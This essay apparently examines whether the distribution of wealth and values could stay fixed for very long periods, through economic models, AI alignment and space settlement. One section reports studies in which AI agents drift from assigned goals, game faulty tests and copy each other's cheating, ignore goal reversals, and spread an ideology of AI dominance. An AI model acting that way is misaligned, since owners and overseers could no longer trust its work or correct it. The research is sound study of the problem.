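Christiano begins with a deliberately unrealistic model. Most of next year's resources come from this year's resources, and whoever controls the old ones controls the new ones. The model tracks values instead of people, since one person can have several values that conflict, and it counts self-interest as a value. If a value starts with a share s of the world's resources, and everyone reinvests everything at the same growth rate g, its share after t years is

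s(1 + g)^t ÷ (1 + g)^t = s.

If some people spend part of their wealth instead, their share falls until very patient investors hold nearly everything. The shares then stop changing, so someone who received 1% of the world's resources could expect to keep 1% indefinitely.

The real world doesn't work like this, mostly because, according to Christiano, people are the most important resource and no amount of property lets anyone control the next generation. Owners therefore gradually lose influence in four ways, and machine workers could stop each of them.

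| Why owners lose influence today | What machine workers could change |
|---|---|
| Children don't reliably share their parents' values | New machines take on the goals their owners choose |
| Most of the world's income goes to workers as wages | Machines do the work, so their owners collect the income |
| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes | Machines that share the owner's values may get votes |
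| Owners die, and their successors want other things | The same machine manager, or a copy of it, can stay in charge |

The second leak is large. Someone with 1% of the world's capital earns only about 0.3% of world product, because most of world product goes to wages. Suppose everyone saves the same fraction of their income and the world's capital grows by 3% a year. This owner then supplies only 0.3% of the new capital, so their share shrinks by about 2% of its value each year and falls to about 0.13% after a century. To prevent that, the owner would have to save more than three times the average fraction of income. If machines did all the work, someone with 1% of the capital would earn 1% of world product and could keep their share by saving the same fraction of income as everyone else.

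*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives a more recent version of the argument. In the past, when rich people accumulated more capital, they drove down the return on it and pushed up wages, because extra hammers aren't much use without more people to swing them. Once robots can replace those people, extra capital stays useful. Capital's share of income has historically been between 20% and 40% in developed countries, and Trammell and Patel expect it to rise to 100%.

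Christiano also considers accidents. If storms destroy 1% of everyone's property each year, growth slows but everyone's share stays the same. If some of an owner's wealth ends up with lucky strangers, those strangers will mostly be machines too, so someone who owns 1% of the machines will own about 1% of the lucky ones.

### What luck does to two equal owners

Some investors will do better than others, as in Tomasik's example of Google and Pets.com. They could avoid this, but only if they all bought a slice of the entire market. Some investments, such as stakes in very new companies, are hard to buy that way, and others are informal, like having been at college with a future president. Christiano accepted the point when a commenter raised it, and replied that the argument implies only that shares are "static in expectation".

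A simple example shows how little that promises. Two owners start with equal fortunes. Each year a coin toss decides which of them gains 20%, and the other gains nothing. The ratio of their fortunes is then

1.2^(first owner's wins − second owner's wins).

Over 100 years, each owner wins 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If one owner is luckier by one standard deviation, the wins split 55 to 45, and that owner ends up with 1.2^10, or about 6, times as much as the other. The gap is at least that wide about 37% of the time, even though each owner's expected share is still exactly half.

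| Years | Ratio if one owner is luckier by one standard deviation | Richer owner's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 320 to 1 | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 83 million to 1 | Over 99.999% |

Fernholz and Fernholz (2014), in *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth*, proved something similar for any number of households. In their model, households live forever and are equally patient and skilled, but each has its own risky investment and can't share the risk with the others. Without redistribution, the richest household's share of total wealth, averaged over time, approaches 100%. In a simulation of a million households, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in annual wealth growth, the richest 1% held about half of the wealth after 500 years and nearly 80% after 1,000.

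Concentration of this kind would not be stable, because the luck can turn. In the example with two owners, the chance that they are never level again between year t and year T is about

(2 ÷ π) × arcsin √(t ÷ T).

Whoever is ahead after 100 years has about a 20% chance of staying ahead until year 1,000, and about a 0.6% chance of lasting until year one million. The yearly risk of being caught is about 1 ÷ (2t) in year t, which falls too slowly for anyone to stay ahead forever. Fernholz and Fernholz also found that another household always overtakes the leader eventually, although the periods of dominance can get longer over time. In a simulation with larger risks, one household held almost all the wealth after a little over 1,000 years, but its dominance lasted less than a few hundred years.

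So extreme inequality could be permanent while the identity of the richest owner, and therefore the dominant values, kept changing.

In this example, even the expected shares change unless the owners start out equal. If one starts with 90% of the wealth, their expected share falls to about 80% after 100 years, 64% after 1,000 and 55% after 10,000. Someone with 90% can gain at most 10 percentage points but can lose up to 90, and after enough coin tosses their initial lead hardly matters.

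Christiano's answer would be exactly right if luck moved wealth between owners without creating any. Suppose the two owners bet a tenth of the smaller fortune on a fair coin every year. Their expected shares then never change, and the owner who starts with 90% has a 90% chance of ending up with nearly everything. That outcome would last, because a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves the poorer owner 1% worse off, and the bets shrink along with that owner's fortune. Some real luck, such as a good invention, creates wealth, and some, such as winning a lawsuit, only moves it.

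An owner who was far ahead could also act before bad luck eroded their lead, by buying up rivals, spreading their investments or paying for an army. But their position would then depend on how they used their wealth rather than on luck.

### Losses that aren't random

In the comments on Christiano's post, Ben Kuhn suggested that shocks such as the world wars could destroy capital very unequally. Christiano answered that wiping out half of all capitalists at random wouldn't change anybody's expected share. Tomasik replied that wartime losses aren't random. People with similar values tend to live near each other, so they lose their property together. Germany's losses in the Second World War were also partly a result of the Nazi regime's values.

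Alliances can also change shares in a predictable direction. When one country looks likely to dominate, others may join forces against it, so that its size makes it more likely to shrink. Or they may side with it, which makes it larger still. Christiano accepts a version of this objection, granting that if 10% of people held some value, everyone else might coordinate to stamp it out, and that machine intelligence would not prevent this.

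Tomasik thinks ordinary redistribution is an example of the same thing. Christiano expects machines to argue as persuasively as humans and seem as sympathetic, so they may well get political representation. He sees no particular reason for politics to reduce the influence of an owner's values if 1% of machine voters shared them. Tomasik answers that coalitions will still take wealth from other coalitions whenever they can. Tomasik seems right, since the other voters can easily outvote a group with 1% of the votes.

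Even small taxes matter over long periods. Suppose a government takes a share τ of everyone's wealth each year and divides the proceeds equally. If nothing else changes the shares, the gap between any owner and the average after t years is

starting gap × (1 − τ)^t.

A wealth tax of 1% a year would halve the gap in 69 years. To leave 90% of the gap after a million years, the tax could take no more than about one ten-millionth of wealth a year.

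In *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth*, Fargione, Lehman and Polasky (2011) simulated 100,000 entrepreneurs who differed only in luck. Splitting each estate between two heirs every 80 years hardly slowed the concentration of wealth, but a tax on the largest 0.1% of inherited fortunes stopped it. Such a tax stabilises the overall level of inequality but doesn't keep particular owners at the top, so it works against the kind of stability Christiano describes.

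Governments might tax machine owners either more or less heavily than they tax the rich today. Trammell and Patel point out that a democracy would no longer need to let people keep their earnings to encourage them to work. But capital would also be easier to move abroad. Suppose investors hold equal amounts of capital at home and abroad, and put all their new money abroad after a tax rise at home. They would have twice as much abroad as at home after around a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return. Trammell and Patel therefore think that only a coordinated global tax would work well, and they are not very hopeful about getting one. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat the taxation of autonomous AGI systems as a harvesting problem, in which the best rate depends on how much people discount the future.

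### Do AI systems keep the goals people give them?

Christiano's argument also depends on machines that take on their owners' goals and keep them, at a price owners will pay. Finnveden and colleagues list this condition as cheap and stable alignment. AI systems now work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so researchers have begun to measure how well they keep to an assigned goal.

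Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails then pushed it towards the other aim, without ever ordering it to switch. The researchers measured

drift = share of budget spent on the goal without pressure − share spent on it under pressure.

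Drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, where 1 is the maximum, when the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. It fell significantly when the instructions emphasized that the stated goal was the model's only one. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), but all four models drifted to some extent.

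In another test, the models first had to pursue a temporary aim, such as making money, and then return to their main goal. The longer they spent on the temporary aim, the more they drifted. This is worrying for Christiano's patient investors, whose machines would spend nearly all their time accumulating wealth for some later purpose.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test of outside pressure on newer models and found practically no drift in any of them. But when those models took over a fund from an older model that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently in the trading tests. Most of the models recovered well in a second simulation, set in an emergency room, so the problem depends on the task.

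Menon and colleagues also reversed the goal partway through, and the standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. Owners who want permanence might like this, but most owners would pay to have it fixed.

The values a model learned in training can matter too. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents broke some of their assigned constraints much more readily than others. The three main factors it identifies are how well the constraint fits the model's values, how much outside pressure the agent faces, and how much material has built up during the task. If developers' training shapes what machines do when values conflict, some of the influence that Christiano assigns to owners will go to developers.

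Models also fail on long tasks in ways that short tests don't reveal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model loses track of what it is doing in some runs and rarely recovers. At 50 tokens a second, 20 million tokens takes less than five days, and a million years is about 80 million times longer than that.

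Owners can pay for supervision. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents commonly plan their work in stages and check the result before they finish, but by then they may have wasted a lot of effort. A supervisor that watches the work as it happens can step in sooner. An agent's drift from its goal is still hard to catch, because each step may look reasonable. There is also no standard way yet to tell whether supervision has worked. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) says that evaluators have no agreed criterion for whether an agent has kept its goal, and that telling drift from sensible adaptation remains an open problem.

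### When machines copy each other

An owner's machines would also have to stay loyal while working with other machines. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that AI agents could eventually interact with each other more often than people interact with each other or with agents.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with about 20,000 AI agents, on how cheating spreads from one agent to another. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

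Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching cheats didn't fully stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents where one agent always cheated, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

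The habit didn't always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of agents that hadn't seen one). But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% comparison rate. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

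These results cover one kind of task, and the agents cheated to pass their own employer's test, not because they had adopted anyone else's values. The models' weights, the numbers set by training, also stayed fixed throughout, so an owner could undo the damage by starting again with a fresh copy. Vaid says it is still an open question whether cheats that get into shared memory or training data would have lasting effects.

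In Christiano's model, how cheating is distributed among owners matters more than the fact that machines cheat. If one machine in a hundred went wrong independently of the others, every large owner would lose about 1% and their shares would stay the same. If a fault spreads through only one owner's machines, that owner loses a great deal and the others lose nothing, much as in a war.

Goals can also spread between agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six an ideology and instructions to spread it. They counted another agent as converted only if it advocated the ideology in its own memory file, which would survive when its other records were wiped. Concern for whales spread fairly easily. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents that used Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5, but not among those that used GPT-5.4,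 Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. The paper calls the risk "real but currently limited".

Keeping machines to their goals has become easier for short tasks, and simple measures such as clear instructions, warnings and fresh copies help a lot. This supports the idea that ordinary owners could keep their machines fairly loyal. It is much weaker evidence that the machines would stay loyal for centuries without supervision, especially if they kept learning from each other.

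### Loyal machines and protected property

Owners have ordinary reasons to pay for loyal AI systems, since an AI fund manager that drifts from its owner's goals loses money and an AI programmer that cheats writes code that doesn't work. Owners would also reinvest to get richer. A fortune's tendency to keep serving its owner's goals would therefore be by-product stability, and better alignment would make it cheaper.

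This lasts only until the owner dies or wants something else. An heir with other values can redirect the machines or spend the fortune. Trammell and Patel think that in an automated economy a family could almost never recover from one extravagant heir, since nobody could earn the money back by working. They expect more people to set up trusts that pass on wealth but stop heirs from spending it quickly. Putting a machine that shares the founder's values in charge of such a trust would take deliberate effort, though perhaps not much.

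Keeping the same share of the world's wealth is harder, because it depends on what everyone else does. The blogger Zvi points out in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel implicitly assume people will respect property claims indefinitely, however large they become. They also assume that humans will go on controlling most of the capital. Christiano likewise warns that much of the world's influence could pass to machines with alien values during the transition.

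Enforcing property rights takes courts, police and armies. People already pay for these to keep themselves safe, so enforcement could also begin as a by-product. But the enforcers would have to protect a few enormous fortunes from a majority that owned almost nothing, and that majority could change the law if it still had the vote. Trammell and Patel note that an army of robots could make revolutions much easier to suppress. They also think ordinary people might keep some power even when nobody needs their work, because technology could give many of them the means to do great damage, such as biological weapons.

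Tomasik observes that almost every political institution that once seemed robust has eventually fallen, from the Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union. Suppose an upheaval happens every 500 years and takes half of each large fortune. Someone who starts with 1% of the world's wealth would have about 0.001% after 5,000 years, however loyal their machines are. The French and Russian revolutions took wealth from the ruling class without destroying the technology that produced it, and a future revolution could do the same. The machines would then serve their new owners just as faithfully, unless someone had built them to refuse.

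## Settlers spreading through space

Distance might protect property better than courts and armies do. A revolution could seize property anywhere on Earth, but the nearest star beyond the Sun is over four light-years away, so anyone trying to seize a settlement there would need years to arrive. MacAskill argues in Forethought's essay on path-dependence that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. Competition matters much more in the model in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), where the settlers who spend everything they have on going further come to dominate the frontier, whatever the first settlers wanted.

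### Whoever gets there first

MacAskill accepts that owners might trade or give away some star systems, but thinks the final division would still depend heavily on the initial one. If systems go to whoever arrives first, the groups with the most power when settlement begins will hold nearly everything. An auction would give nearly everything to the richest bidders. People could agree on a fairer procedure, but any mistake in it might last as long as the results of a race or an auction.

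Owners would keep what they had for ordinary reasons, and the people who chose the procedure might only want to avoid a dispute. Any permanence would be a by-product, and maintaining it could take very few resources if defence were easy enough.

The race might also start soon after AGI. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how humanity could send self-copying probes to distant galaxies, using power from a Dyson sphere (a swarm of solar collectors around the sun). Fixed launchers would accelerate the probes, since rockets waste most of their energy carrying their own fuel. The title refers to the result that about six hours of the sun's output would be enough to begin settling the whole reachable universe. According to a LessWrong summary of the paper, taking Mercury apart could provide the material for the Dyson sphere. At 80% of the speed of light or less, two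 probes per target would be enough for one to survive collisions with dust.

Six hours of the Sun's total output is a small amount of energy only for a civilisation that already has a lot of industry in space. Humanity would take more than ten billion years to use that much energy at today's rate. But if AGI made industry grow explosively, humanity might have that much industry in space within decades.

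In Forethought's version, each probe carries an AGI and tiny general-purpose robots, which build an industrial base and then a radio telescope array to receive further instructions. A group could therefore claim a galaxy first and decide what to do with it later, which makes an early launch more attractive.

### Could defenders hold on forever?

An attacker can use only what survives the journey, while a defender has the output of a whole star. But distance gives less warning than one might expect. If an attacker sets out from D light-years away at a speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light, the defender sees the launch only

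D ÷ v − D

years before the attacker arrives. From 100 light-years away, an attacker at half the speed of light gives 100 years' warning. At 99% of the speed of light, the defender gets one year.

Fast objects are also weapons. One kilogram at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Launchers that could settle the galaxy using few resources could also bombard it. Destroying a settlement might be much easier than capturing it. The attacker would gain little, but the owner's values would still lose their influence there.

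Writers disagree about how violent space would be. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls the philosopher Phil Torres's grim account of conflict between settlements "Hobbesian" and largely unpersuasive. In a discussion of a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one commenter put the chance that space favours defenders in most respects at about 80%. This is a guess, and nobody has experience of interstellar war to check it against.

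MacAskill acknowledges that past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary because people invented ways round them. Defenders in space would keep their advantage only if they still had it at technological maturity, when invention stops. A lasting advantage also depends on physics that we may have wrong. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) describes settlement by probes as feasible, but cautions that a change in our understanding of physics or cosmology could dramatically alter that assessment.

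Assadi cites the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on remote islands in the Indian Ocean, as a historical precedent. Farmers displaced most foragers on good land elsewhere, but for thousands of years they couldn't reach these islands. Some Andamanese still live much as their ancestors did. The sea was a strong defence until people built better ships, so the example supports both the idea that distance protects unusual ways of life and the worry that the protection ends.

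The expansion of the universe might eventually provide a defence that no invention could overcome. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years it will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. Until then, settlers in different groups could still attack one another, and those in the same group would remain within reach of one another afterwards.

Large owners don't need every star system to be safe. Someone with 100 million systems could lose one in ten million each year, or about ten a year at first, and still hold 90% of them after a million years. They would be in serious trouble only if they lost many systems at once, for example because an attacker found a weakness that all the systems shared. The radio link that brings new instructions is an obvious candidate, since a rival who could forge the instructions wouldn't need to send ships.

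Even a perfect defence would only keep others out, and the settlers or their descendants could still change their minds. Messages between distant star systems take thousands of years, so a founder on Earth couldn't correct the settlers in time.

### Hanson's race to the frontier

In Hanson's model, settlers travel as "seeds" that land at a star, grow a colony there, and launch more seeds. A settlement's average speed across space is

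x ÷ (s + x ÷ v),

where x is how far each seed flies, v is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and s is how many years a colony grows before launching. The table assumes that seeds fly 100 light-years at a time, at 90% of the speed of light.

| Years spent at each star | Average speed, as a share of the speed of light | Time to cross the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 120,000 years |
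| 50 | 62% | 160,000 years |
| 100 | 47% | 210,000 years |
| 1,000 | 9% | 1.1 million years |

Settlers fall behind if they stay to build something they enjoy before moving on, but if they leave too soon, they can't produce enough seeds. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, the colony has N ÷ A successors on average. Hanson shows that at the leading edge this average must be exactly 1. If it were higher, some settlers could launch a little earlier and pull ahead of the rest without dying out.

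This can be extremely wasteful. A colony might launch a trillion seeds so that one survives. If the danger is the same at every point of the journey, seeds twice as tough would each have a one in a million chance of surviving instead of one in a trillion. A million of them would do as well as a trillion ordinary ones, so settlers at the edge would be willing to spend up to a million times more resources on each one.

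Nobody at the frontier needs to want this at the start. The model requires only that settlers' values differ or can mutate, that colonies make their own decisions, and that the process lasts long enough. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* says that those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered.

The model also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems. When Dai raised enforcement in a 1998 email exchange, Hanson replied that the hard part would be catching settlers who slipped ahead. Without property rights, settlers already move at the fastest speed they can sustain, so the resources needed to catch someone rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Any effective rule would therefore have to control who leaves.

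Hanson and MacAskill disagree less than it first appears, because their arguments cover different stages of settlement. Hanson's is about who will come to own star systems. He assumes that the first seed to land at a star gets to keep it, and ignores differences in the resources needed to defend one. MacAskill's argument starts once star systems have owners. A race that selects for speed could be followed by a permanent division among the winners, in which case both would be right.

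### A stable result that nobody chose

Far from its origin, Hanson's expansion could settle into a travelling wave that keeps the same shape as it moves. Settlers behind the leading edge take longer over each stop, and stragglers are in a hurry to catch up. The wave therefore leaves few people and large amounts of unused resources behind it. (Hanson devised the model partly to explain why we see no aliens.)

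Behaviour at the frontier could stay the same for as long as there was empty space ahead, without anyone trying to preserve it, because settlers who tried another way of life would fall behind. This stability could still end if the settlers met another civilisation, ran out of empty systems, or invented something that changed the best strategy. The model excludes the last possibility by holding technology fixed.

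It is less clear who would end up living in the systems the wave had passed. In another 1998 email exchange, someone suggested that some probes would mutate into "squatters" and settle where the pioneers had been. Hanson found this plausible but hadn't modelled it, and wasn't sure how much such probes would mutate. If the probes copied themselves as reliably as Finnveden and colleagues think possible, mutation might be too rare to matter, and selection could then act only on differences that existed when the settlers left.

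Competition could change what settlers' minds are like, as well as how they spread. Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, describes scenarios in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits help intelligent life succeed.

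Assadi explains how this might happen to digital minds, which are easy to copy and modify. Employers would make more copies of the ones that worked best. These might be the most focused, or the ones that most enjoyed working or most feared doing a bad job. Traits that didn't help would disappear, as whales' ancestors lost their feet. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds would stop being conscious because consciousness didn't help them compete.

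The AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe calls this kind of process value erosion. EA Forum's *Value erosion* quotes his description of it as the spread of "forms of life" that lock in bad values by outcompeting others. By calling the values bad, Dafoe goes further than Assadi, who defines an evolutionary future only as one that competition takes in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and leaves open whether it would be good.

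### Three ways to stop competition from deciding

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, and a strong advantage for defenders.

A world government could ban practices that nobody wants but that give a competitive advantage. One country might become strong enough to impose such a government if its economy grew much faster than the rest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. Even a 95% share might not be enough. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than its economic size would suggest.

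Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day, and enforced these rules themselves. States might similarly enforce treaties themselves, by putting money in escrow that violators would lose or by jointly building robots to enforce the terms.

But a machine that a rival helped to build may be difficult to trust. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear disarmament inspection software that looked correct but secretly gave false results. The winning program made an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

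The timing is also harder for settlers than for fishers, because a rule about who may settle where has to be in place before the ships leave. A message sent later can barely overtake a ship that travels at nearly the speed of light. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that the mix of personalities among our descendants in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during one crucial era. They might use that coordination to choose patient settlers or leave some systems alone, but without it, competition will determine who settles where.

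Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound. The probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

The table shows what different beliefs imply.

| No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defence | All three absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
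| 50% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 38% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |

The numbers are only illustrations, and Assadi doesn't recommend any in particular. But putting the chance below 1% requires being quite confident about the future, for example by thinking each condition 80% likely to hold if the ones before it fail. The figures assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, the 10% in the first row falls to 8%.

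The later probabilities are conditional. A world may lack a single government because conquest is difficult, and strong defence makes conquest difficult. Someone who thinks strong defence is 60% likely overall should therefore perhaps think it more likely in a world that has stayed divided, which would lower the product.

The true probability could be higher than the product because each condition only gives people an opportunity to choose. A world government might not use its power, or might last a million years and then break up into competing states with most of the future still ahead. Defenders would have to be willing to give up some consumption now for the sake of the distant future. Finnveden pointed out to Assadi that the problem returns each time civilisations from different planets meet.

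The product is a lower bound only if competition is certain to decide the future when all three conditions are absent. It might not, because rivals could compete fiercely without any particular values having an advantage. If there were a 50% chance of this, the 10% in the first row would fall to 5%, and the other rows would also halve.

### Do values affect who wins?

Settlers with unusual values could compete first and act on those values later. Assadi credits Shulman with the first version of this argument and Christiano with developing it. A group that wanted to fill the galaxy with art, for example, could behave exactly like Hanson's fastest settlers until it was safe from rivals, and then start on the art. A star like the sun shines for about ten billion years, so a group that spent the first century at each star entirely on expansion would give up only about a hundred-millionth of the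 star's lifetime output.

This works only if the race doesn't use up what the group needs afterwards, such as the material in its planets. It also takes great patience, but the race selects for it. In Hanson's travelling wave, settlers are infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep up with the wave.

Loyal AI could make it easier to keep competition from shaping people's values. People could leave the trading, fighting and settling to machines, and take as long as they liked to decide what goals that work should serve. Competition would then determine how much each group controlled but not what it wanted. The machines would have to keep their owners safe and protect them from manipulation. Preventing this would be difficult because people need to hear other people's arguments to think well about their values, and rivals with powerful AI could use those same conversations to manipulate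 them.

One reason to doubt this separation is that preserving their values slows settlers down. A careful settler has to check that each new colony will share its aims, while a settler who is happy with any successful descendants does not. If checking added one year to each stop, a careful group making 1,000 stops across the galaxy would arrive 1,000 years later than a group that didn't check. History offers some support for this. Britain lost control of its American colonies, but they went on to spread the English language and much of English law. The most powerful societies today are also not the ones that try hardest to stop their members' values from changing.

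Checking would probably take the most effort while technology was still changing, because each new design might behave in ways that nobody had tested. After technological maturity, settlers could copy an old design exactly, and correcting errors takes few resources. Skipping the checks might then give almost no advantage. It would still give an advantage to settlers who left before maturity, for as long as they kept improving their machines.

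Another reason for doubt is that a population's values can drift even if no member's values do, as in Tomasik's society of many agents. In a 2018 post that Tomasik quotes, Hanson accepts that designers might protect an AI's values by keeping them in small modules, with several copies, insulated from the rest of the system. The values of each such AI might drift much less than a person's do, but Hanson still expects the values of the whole population to drift through competition and shifts in influence.

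As with norms that spread while technology stands still, a very small advantage would be enough for one type of settler to dominate. If a type starts with 1% of all colonies and its numbers grow 0.01 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, it will have 99% after about 92,000 years, which is less time than light takes to cross the Milky Way. But this shift would stop once the empty systems ran out, as long as owners could defend what they had.

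The effect of selection before then depends on how many times settlers stop on the way. Suppose two types start equally common, and one produces 1% more successful colonies at each stop.

| Length of each flight | Stops across the Milky Way | Final share of the better type |
|---|---|---|
| 100 light-years | 1,000 | 99.995% |
| 1,000 light-years | 100 | 73% |
| 10,000 light-years | 10 | 52.5% |
| 100,000 light-years | 1 | 50.2% |

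Hanson's result therefore depends on many short flights, with selection acting at each one. But Armstrong and Sandberg's launchers could aim at distant galaxies directly from the solar system, and MacAskill expects there to be enough energy to reach every star system in the Milky Way as well. If settlers reached most places in a single flight, there would be little selection along the way.

An early start would then matter a great deal. A slower group that leaves h years before a faster one gets there first out to a distance of

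h ÷ (1 ÷ slower speed − 1 ÷ faster speed)

light-years, with speeds again as fractions of the speed of light. At 98% of the speed of light, a group with a ten-year lead over rivals who travel at 99% would be first to everything within about 970 light-years. With a lead of 1,000 years, it would be first across nearly the whole width of the galaxy. In that case, the owners of the first launchers would have far more influence over the division of the stars than competition between their descendants would.
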